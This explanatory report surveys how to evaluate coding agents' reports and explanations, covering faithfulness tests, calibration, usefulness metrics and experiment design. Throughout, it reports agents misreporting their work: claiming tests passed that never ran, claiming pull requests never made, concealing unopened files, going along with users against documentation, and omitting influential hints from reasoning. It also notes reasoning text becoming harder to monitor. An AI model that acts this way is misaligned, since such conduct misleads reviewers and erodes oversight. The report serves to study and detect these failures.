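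Checking individual claims against what the agent did gives more direct evidence of whether its reports are true. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" but had only searched the test files for words and never run a test. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that creates one.

The researchers tried to automate this check with a language model, which found support in the logs for 66 of 99 sampled claims. A person who read the same logs found support for only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The person's results don't give a good estimate for all claims either, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle.

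### How common false reports are

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) sampled from SWE-chat. Researchers compared the reports with the preceding conversation and tool records. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. A claim didn't count as unsupported merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

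Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The reviewer could have seen this edit in the diff, but the claim about its effect was false. The new code called a routine that discarded every instruction it received, because each began with a comment.

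These admitted cases leave out errors that no user noticed. Discovering an error late also created extra work, since each problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time to deal with.

Other studies found fewer false reports. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agent configurations worked on small repositories that each offered a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps the study could check.

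These results don't contradict the 37% figure, because an agent can run the tests and still overstate what they show. The repositories in the first study were also small, whereas SWE-chat covers whatever developers asked for, often over long sessions.

*Low-Cost Assays* also found that when users insisted on something the repository's documentation contradicted, some agents always pointed out the contradiction, but Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning it. In the password case, such an agent might never tell a reviewer that the security rules require the logout.

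Automated checking may work better than the failed attempt on the 99 claims suggests. Yang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier trace and a guide to common false claims. Its F1 score, which combines missed errors with false alarms, averaged 93% over the two labels. The same model scored about 13 points lower when only asked to find unfaithful claims, which suggests that telling a checker what to look for matters. The team that wrote the guide also produced the test labels, so the detector still needs an independent test.

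### Testing what caused a decision

A log doesn't show why an agent made a decision, so to test faithfulness, researchers change something that might influence the decision, see whether the decision changes, and then see whether the explanation mentions it. For the password ticket, the test could work like this:

1. Run the agent on the ticket and note which code it edits.
2. Run it again with an added remark, such as "A senior engineer suspects the session check".
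3. Keep the cases where the agent edits the session check only with the remark.
4. Read whether its explanation mentions the remark.

If the agent gives only technical reasons in these cases, its explanation has left out something that affected the edit.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), adding biasing cues to questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically changed the models' answers but that the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

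In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate faithfulness. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting such hints, and the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

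Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer changed to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other models. The results for the five hints in text form were:

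| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged (Claude judge) | Hint acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| "The grading system expects this" | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

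By Claude's judgements, the overall acknowledgement rate was 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages depend on how researchers word the hints and what they count as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points because one counts any mention of the professor, while the other has Claude decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

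Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that models can give different answers to identical inputs, and argues that existing tests don't allow for this. If a model happened to switch to the hinted answer, its explanation would be counted as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. This matters most for hints that rarely change the answer. The hint about an earlier answer changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the unauthorised answer key, so chance could account for more of the earlier-answer hint's low score. Running each question several times with and without the hint would help to separate chance from the hint's effect.

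Another objection, from the subtitle of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the password case, the engineer's remark might lead the agent to open the session code, and what it finds there might lead it to make the edit. An explanation that cites only the code would then be incomplete, but the reason it gives would be real. An agent that mentions the remark also passes the test even if it invents the rest of its explanation.

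*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Whether the stated reason is enough

The hint test covers only factors a researcher thinks of in advance. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to account for the model's output.

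An older version of the idea applies to explanations that pick out words from the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the measure as

insufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

where s(x) is the model's score for its chosen label on the full text x, and s(x_R) is its score when only the selected words R remain. If the probability of "bug" falls from 0.80 on the whole ticket to 0.75 on the words "logged out", the result is 0.05, and those words are nearly enough.

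An explanation in ordinary sentences may not quote any words that could be kept, so Nguyen and colleagues use the model itself to build the test:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

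If an agent gives different answers in cases that fit the same explanation, the explanation left out something that mattered. Suppose the agent explains, "I labelled this a bug because users lose their session after a reset". A new ticket might report the same problem but add that the security rules end every session on purpose. If the agent labels that ticket "expected behaviour", its original explanation was insufficient.

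Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another if the output can vary while the explanation stays the same. For example, the explanation above may be sufficient for a company whose tickets never concern a deliberate logout. The researchers have the model write the inputs so that the inputs reflect what the model treats as possible.

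In the study, models' explanations were generally insufficient, even under these favourable conditions. Larger or more accurate models did not do much better. The best and worst scores could be predicted from the models' internal activity, which might eventually help to flag poor explanations. But an insufficient explanation can still be true, because it may name a real cause and omit another, as a short summary of any complicated decision would.

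Other tests examine individual factors. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changed the factors that eight models cited and recorded whether the output changed, then kept those factors and recorded whether the output stayed the same. Factors the models ranked higher tended to matter more, which suggests that their explanations were at least partly informative. But Admoni, Amir and colleagues found in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that the parts of the input that influence an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasises.

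Nobody can check these tests against the true cause of a decision, because nobody fully knows how such a model reaches one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that its comparison of measures can't show which comes closest to genuine faithfulness. A claim that an agent's explanations are "90% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

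### What reasoning text reveals

A reviewer who sees only a model's final answer may miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning text that the model wrote beforehand. In Young's experiment, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for their reasons.

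Reviewers often don't have the full reasoning text. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* contained any reasoning text, and the median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had saved summaries.

Newer models don't necessarily write more revealing reasoning text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Astra is less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions. Better behaviour therefore doesn't always come with more informative reasoning text. The monitoring result comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra gives false reasons in ordinary coding work.

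Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend a design used in Astra and eventually produce models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Although this is a forecast, it is a reason not to build a review process that relies on reasoning text alone.

### Stated confidence

An agent's explanation may include how sure it is that the work is right. The statement "I am 90% confident" is about whether the patch works, not about the record or the cause of an edit, and a reviewer can test it only against results over many patches. Those results show whether the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the patches rated at 90% confidence work, and whether it discriminates, meaning that working patches get higher ratings than faulty ones.

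*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software changes. One agent wrote each patch, and a second agent built on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
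| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patches that Gemini rated near 100% worked about 20% of the time. In the earlier merge problem, where merging a working patch scores 1 and merging a faulty one scores −3, merging those patches would score 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 on average.

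Good calibration alone wouldn't solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates to fit the actual results, which reduced the typical gap between stated and actual success to about one percentage point. But rescaling keeps the patches in the same order, so it can't help a reviewer choose between them. An agent that gave every patch a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated in this test, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish good patches from bad ones.

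Estimates of the chance of success tended to be slightly more informative when made before any code existed than after reading the patch, though the differences weren't statistically significant. On one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a patch that looked plausible, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, cutting the share of faulty patches that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent rated a one-line fix at 85% in an ordinary review. When asked to look for bugs, it noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and rated the fix at 25%. That objection is more valuable than the lower rating because a developer could check it in the code. For GPT, looking for bugs lowered the ratings of good and faulty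 patches almost equally.

The agents that made the estimates could read the code but not run it. An agent that can run tests has better evidence but doesn't always use it. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method.

Other studies found stated confidence more useful on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), discrimination ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 across four models. In *EET* (2026), patches rated below 40 out of 100 passed 9% to 14% of the time, while those rated above 90 passed 64% to 93%, depending on the agent and model.

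Low confidence from these agents is therefore a good reason to send a patch back, but high confidence can still mislead. In the merge problem, merging patches with a 93% chance of being correct scores 0.72 on average, while merging patches with a 64% chance scores −0.44. A reviewer who reads "over 90" can't tell which of these chances applies without a record of how that agent's earlier patches on similar work turned out. SWE-bench Pro is demanding, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files, so a record from easy tickets may not apply to hard ones.

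### Whether a false reason can still be useful

A reviewer deciding about one patch, like one approving an action in advance, can often rely on a justification that isn't the real cause. If the agent says it edited the session check because the check decides when sessions end, the reviewer can confirm in the code that it does, even if the agent actually chose the check because it was the first search result.

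A false claim about the record of the agent's actions can cause harm immediately. A reviewer who believes that the agent ran every test may skip the test that would have exposed the fault. For a decision about one patch, an explanation's accuracy about the record and the code therefore matters more than its faithfulness to the agent's reasoning.

But this separation isn't complete, because the real cause of a decision can show where a patch is likely to be wrong. A reviewer who knew that the agent had taken the first search result would have a reason to look at the others. An agent that writes its reasons after choosing an edit can also pick only the true facts that favour that edit, and the reviewer may mistake this selection for a balanced assessment.

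The real cause of a decision matters most to someone who has to predict what the agent will do next. A developer who thinks the agent traced the session logic may trust it with a similar ticket. But if the agent just edits the first search result, it will fail whenever the right code is further down the list. A team that wants to repair the agent also needs to know the real cause, because teaching it more about sessions wouldn't change how it picks a file.

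Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with prediction. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions about cases described by a few facts, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the first model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is

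normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₁ is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation and A₀ is their accuracy without it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it has removed 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 27%.

Explanations from every model improved predictions on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. This doesn't conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding, because an explanation can improve a prediction without containing everything that determines the answer. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor was wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although a reader who relied on the stated principle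 would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 36% to 32%, and the drop was similar or smaller for the other model families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit apparently doesn't depend on that knowledge, since another model's guess at the reasons helped almost as much. The study didn't include human readers or coding tasks, so the benefit to a reviewer could be larger or smaller.

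A team deciding whether to give an agent more freedom can test its behaviour directly. The team could assign it ten tickets in which the right code isn't the first search result and count how often it edits the right place. If it usually does, that is good evidence that search order doesn't determine where the agent edits, whatever reasons it gives.

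## How usefulness is measured

Researchers usually measure how good an explanation is in one of four ways. They ask readers how satisfied they are with it, have readers predict what the system will do, check whether readers make the right decision, or give the explanation to a language model and see which questions it can answer. Checking readers' decisions is the only method that directly measures how much an explanation improves a reviewer's decisions, but it is expensive.

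| Measure | In the password case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The reviewer rates the agent's report | Whether the report left out something important |
| Prediction | The reviewer predicts which code the agent would edit for a similar ticket | Whether the edit is right |
| Decision | The reviewer merges or rejects the patch and names any fault | What the reviewer learns for later patches |
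| Model reader | A language model answers questions about the patch from the report alone | Whether a busy developer would read the report |

### Ratings of satisfaction

Many studies use or adapt a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018). The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues took seven attributes of explanations from earlier psychological research: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They turned these into statements, and users rate how strongly they agree with each one.

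As *Beyond Satisfaction* describes, they checked nine questions with a content validity ratio. The usual formula is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where nₑ is the number of judges, out of N, who call a question essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if half do. It shows whether a question seems to belong in the questionnaire, but not whether people who give high ratings have understood more.

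Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist for the "goodness" of an explanation. Researchers who did not build the system should fill it in, and their ratings can differ from a reviewer's. In the password case, a reviewer may well rate "Fixed, all tests pass" as complete, but an expert who had read the trace would mark it down.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios, and their ratings for completeness, consistency and trust were mostly higher when their overall satisfaction was higher. Good explanations may be good in several ways, but readers who like an explanation may also rate it highly on everything, so several high ratings are weaker evidence than they seem.

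Ratings can be more informative when people judge an explanation against the trace of the agent's run. Vineis and colleagues had people rate narratives of agent runs on separate criteria. When a language model wrote the narrative directly from the trace, 73% of the completeness ratings were positive, which on its own would have been a reason to recommend these narratives. But for 46% of the narratives, raters disagreed outright that the text was faithful to the trace.

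A team may still want to know whether its developers like an explanation, because they will probably stop reading one that annoys them.

### Predicting what the system will do

Prediction tests have right and wrong answers, so they depend less on how readers feel. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output on new inputs. In their counterfactual tests, people predicted how the output would change when the input changed. Few of the methods clearly helped. LIME improved predictions for tables of data, and a method based on typical examples helped in the counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

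An explanation can easily spoil a prediction test by giving away the answer. Someone who reads "this is a bug because users lose their session" can predict the label "bug" without understanding the classifier. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student receives the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test, and they measure the explanations' value by how much the student's accuracy improves.

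*InterroLang* (2023) describes a test that recorded both predictions and opinions. Participants asked for explanations one at a time and guessed the model's label when they felt ready. They then marked each explanation they had used as helpful or unhelpful, so the researchers could compare these marks with the accuracy of the guesses. However, four of the six participants were authors of the paper.

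A coding agent has no short list of possible outputs, so a prediction test needs a narrower question, such as whether the agent would ask before changing security code. The answers can help a team decide how much freedom to give the agent, but they don't show whether the current patch is correct.

### Finding errors and deciding correctly

Researchers measure how explanations affect decisions by giving people cases with known answers, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they decide correctly. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with an agent that had learned to play the video game Space Invaders. Its makers had hidden the position of the agent's own ship from it. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw explanations showing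 how the game would have to differ for the agent to act differently.

A reviewer can make the correct decision for the wrong reason. They might reject the password patch because of its coding style without noticing the security problem. Researchers can detect this by asking reviewers to name the fault.

Rachum and colleagues propose judging explanation methods by how well they help developers repair agents. A developer would get a method for explaining an agent's behaviour and a deliberately broken agent, such as one that controls the cooling of a data centre but has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The score would be how well the agent performs after the repair. Two comparison conditions would show how well developers do with no explanation method and how well they could do with a perfect diagnosis, which they would get as a description of the fault. The proposal has no results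 yet.

Decision tests take more work than questionnaires because someone has to establish the right answer for every case and reviewers have to spend time on each one. They also don't measure what reviewers learn for later patches unless the researchers test the reviewers again.

### A language model as the reader

A language model can take such a test in seconds. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) describes an early version, HumanEvalExplain, in which a model explains a correct function and then has to write it again from the explanation alone. If the new code passes the function's tests, the explanation counts as good. *Beyond Lexical Similarity* also scores documentation by whether it enables accurate code. Both methods reward completeness, so a line-by-line paraphrase of the code could score well without saving a reviewer any work.

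*RACE-Bench* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether an agent's explanations match a reference in meaning. Someone must supply a reference for every task, and the result depends on the model's judgment.

Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplainBench*, base the right answers on what the code does. Two of them had also built AutoCodeSherpa, the system that explains bugs as runnable tests. Their benchmark asks about the intended behaviour of the buggy code and about the effect of the agent's patch. According to Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the paper, each subject has questions about the whole program and about one place in the code:

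| | Whole program | One place in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Which condition is missing from this test? | What value should this expression have? |
| Effect of the patch | What result does this test give before and after the patch? | What value does this expression have after the patch, or did the patch change nothing? |

GPT-5-mini reads the explanation and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running tests and recording how variables changed while the program ran. GPT-5-mini can also answer that the explanation contains too little information, which helps separate vague explanations from misleading ones.

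In the password case, the agent might report, "Users now stay logged in after a reset, as they should." This report describes the effect of the patch accurately but misstates the intended behaviour. The model would correctly answer yes when asked whether an old session does survive a reset after the patch. It would also answer yes when asked whether an old session should survive a reset, which is wrong because of the security rule.

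The benchmark ranks agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether their patches work. Sina reports a comparison of five agents on 297 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. trae-agent fixed the most issues but ranked fourth for explanations, while OpenHands ranked fourth for fixes and first for explanations. The agents described a program's overall behaviour better than the behaviour of particular functions. mini-SWE-agent scored lowest for explanations, but it was not instructed to give one, so its rank may reflect its instructions more than its ability to explain.

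Pan and colleagues also found that explanations often claim a patch is correct when it isn't. Sina describes a case in which the agent Lingxi reported that it had completely resolved a bug. The test that reproduced the bug never ran the method Lingxi had changed, so the patch had no effect on the test.

False claims of success complicate the scores as well. In the earlier merge problem, 70% of patches were correct. If the only question were "Does the patch work?", a report that always read "fixed" would lead the model to the right answer 70% of the time, although the report has no value to a reviewer. Now suppose another agent reports "fixed" for 60% of its correct patches and 10% of its faulty ones, and "not fixed" for the rest. Its score would be slightly lower:

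0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

But a reviewer who merged only the patches this agent called fixed would score 0.42 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.33 per patch, compared with 0 for sending everything back. The actual questions are more detailed, but the same problem can affect any question whose answer depends on whether the patch works. Scoring correct and faulty patches separately would reveal this problem.

### An agent that corrects explanations

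Pan and colleagues responded to the false claims by building an audit agent, which runs additional tests on a patch and uses the results to check and refine the explanation. It improved the explanations of every agent they evaluated. For the password patch, such an agent might test a reset and replace "Fixed, all tests pass" with "Users stay logged in after a reset, even in sessions opened before it". A reviewer who knew the security rule could then reject the patch.

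The extra tests can also be wrong. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmark results, notes that a model may write a test with a wrong expectation. Its audit agent builds one copy of the code with the coding agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with no patch. The unpatched copy exposes any benchmark test that passes without a fix. The audit agent also writes new tests for suspected faults, and a second agent rejects those that require behaviour the task didn't specify.

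The second agent relies only on the task description to decide what the code should do. For the password ticket, it would probably accept a test that requires users to stay logged in, because the ticket doesn't mention the security rule.

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) looks for contradictions instead. Its method alters the buggy program and prompts the model to explain how to fix the new version. If the alteration gives the program a different bug, the new explanation shouldn't apply to the original program. If the model responds that it does, the method counts this as evidence that the original explanation is wrong. The method could miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

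### Whether a model can stand in for a developer

Tests with a model reader probably favour long explanations, because a language model doesn't tire or give up on a long report, as developers do. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and the developers whom Kumar and colleagues watched read the agent's explanation after fewer than a third of its code changes. If a report mentions in its twentieth paragraph that nothing tested a password reset, a model can use that sentence to answer a question, but many developers will never see it.

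The model may also have learned the answer in training. Prathifkumar (2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 identified the buggy files in SWE-bench tasks with 76% accuracy from the issue text alone. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, in *Augmenting Evaluation for Code Reasoning*, quote a clearer case from OpenAI, in which Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and reference patch when given only the task's ID. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists such contamination among the problems with benchmarks of this kind.

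ExplainBench takes its issues from SWE-bench Verified. Sina reports that the researchers chose a weaker model as the reader so that it would rely on the explanation. That should make it less likely to answer without using the explanation, but a more direct safeguard is to ask the same questions with no explanation and count only the improvement. In ALMANACS, a benchmark cited by Rachum and colleagues, a language model predicted another model's behaviour, and no explanation method beat having no explanation.

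Models and people may also need different information. Khatib (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, found that agents benefit from reports that include executable information and locate the bug precisely. Readable descriptions and plain-language steps to reproduce the bug, which developers have long valued, helped agents little or were even associated with lower success. These agents were fixing bugs, not judging explanations, but models that judge explanations may favour similar information.

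There is some evidence that models and people agree. For ExplainBench, according to Sina, two researchers answered 40 randomly chosen questions and a third settled their disagreements. The model's answers agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.7). This suggests that the model answers much as a careful person would, but a developer with ten patches to review may read an explanation quite differently.

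Studies outside software development are divided on whether language models can stand in for people. Rachum and colleagues cite one in which models reached the same conclusions as people when evaluating explanations. They also cite a caution, from another study, that models don't always reproduce how much people's behaviour varies. A model could therefore prefer the same explanation as a group of developers but underestimate how many of them would miss a fault.

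If another agent will read the explanation, a model reader represents the actual user. Rachum and colleagues argue this about their own benchmark, because agents increasingly do debugging work that engineers used to do. Even then, answering questions may be too easy a test. Rachum and colleagues cite a study of tools for auditing AI models in which tools that scored well on their own often failed to help an agent investigate.

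A team could check whether a model can substitute for developers in testing explanations by giving the same 20 explanations to both. If the explanations that help the model most also help the developers most, the team can use the model to discard weak drafts and have developers test only the few that remain.

### Designing an experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether the agent's reports help its reviewers decide what to merge. Every reviewer should see the diff and the trace, and the team should randomly assign one of three conditions to each case:

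- no report,
- the agent's report,
- a plausible but uninformative report of about the same length.

The uninformative report for the password patch might read:

> I looked at how the project handles sessions and changed the code to fit the ticket. The change follows the project's conventions and should be easy to maintain.

Comparing developers who see the agent's report with developers who see no report shows whether displaying it is worthwhile. The team also needs a comparison with an uninformative report to tell whether the content helps, because seeing any report might make developers take more care. A random heatmap, for example, improved people's judgements of hotel reviews, and without such a control, researchers could have credited the improvement to the information in the heatmap.

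The faulty patches can come from the team's own history, or the team can plant faults. Past faults are realistic, but the team knows only about those that someone eventually found, and reviewers may remember them. The team knows what the planted faults are and can model them on the kinds that tend to go unnoticed. Software can also produce planted faults in large numbers. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, 2026) presents a model trained to insert bugs.

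The team has to plant a fault before the agent writes its report, because otherwise the report describes different code. One way is to leave the security rule out of the agent's instructions and let it make the mistake itself. Another is to put defects in code that the agent must review, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026). They asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared the final reports with the transcripts. In two thirds of the runs the agent didn't open every file, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in the runs where they covered every file. Cases like these would suit an experiment on explanations, because the team would know what the agent missed and what it falsely claimed.

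The team also needs patches that it has confirmed are correct, since a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on 112 security bugs. A third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash still failed tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix. One patch for PHP stopped a crash by returning an error for any unusual input, which also broke legitimate uses. If the team labelled such a patch correct, it would count a careful reviewer's rejection as a mistake.

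Expert opinion has limits too. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by the research organisation METR in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests, but they also approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. Some of the rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion, so the team should use faults that it can demonstrate with a test.

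Each patch should appear equally often in each condition, so that an easy patch doesn't favour one condition. A reviewer should see each patch only once, and the patches should be in random order because someone who has just caught a fault may look harder at the next patch.

The team should separately record reviewers' accuracy on faulty patches, accuracy on correct patches, time and confidence. A report might help reviewers catch more faults but also make them reject more correct patches, and a single accuracy figure could hide both effects. An explanation can also raise reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

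The team should choose its main measure before it sees any results. If it tests four independent measures at the usual 5% level and the report has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose that 24 reviewers each judge one patch, 12 with the agent's report and 12 without it. If 10 reviewers with the report are right and 8 without it are, the report seems to have raised accuracy from 67% to 83%.

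Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this result would be if the report made no difference. In that case, the same 18 reviewers would have been right in either group, and chance alone decided how many of them got the report. The probability that k of them did is

P(k) = C(12, k) × C(12, 18 − k) / C(24, 18)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The most likely outcome is an even split of 9 and 9, with a probability of about 0.36. Every other outcome is at least as uneven as 10 and 8, so

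p = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

A difference at least this large would therefore occur by chance about 64% of the time. Even if the first group got 12 out of 12 correct and the second got 8 out of 12, p would be about 0.09. The second group's score would have to fall to 7 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.04).

The result doesn't show that the report is useless either, because a rough 95% interval for its effect runs from 17 percentage points worse to 51 points better. The experiment is almost no help in deciding whether to keep the report.

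If the true rates were 67% and 83%, the team would need somewhat over 100 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the ten developers in Joshi's study, the difference would probably have gone undetected.

Few teams have 200 reviewers, but each reviewer can judge several patches. Eight decisions by one person are less informative than eight decisions by different people, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If each reviewer judges m patches in one condition and the correlation between their results is ρ, the team needs more decisions by a factor of

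1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each reviewer judges eight patches and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The team would need about 180 decisions, or 23 reviewers, in each group. It can often use fewer if each reviewer works in every condition on different patches, because the comparison then partly accounts for differences in how careful reviewers are.

A team with only five or six reviewers can still learn from watching them work. If three of them overlook the same warning in the report, the team has found something to fix, even though it can't estimate how much the report improves their decisions.
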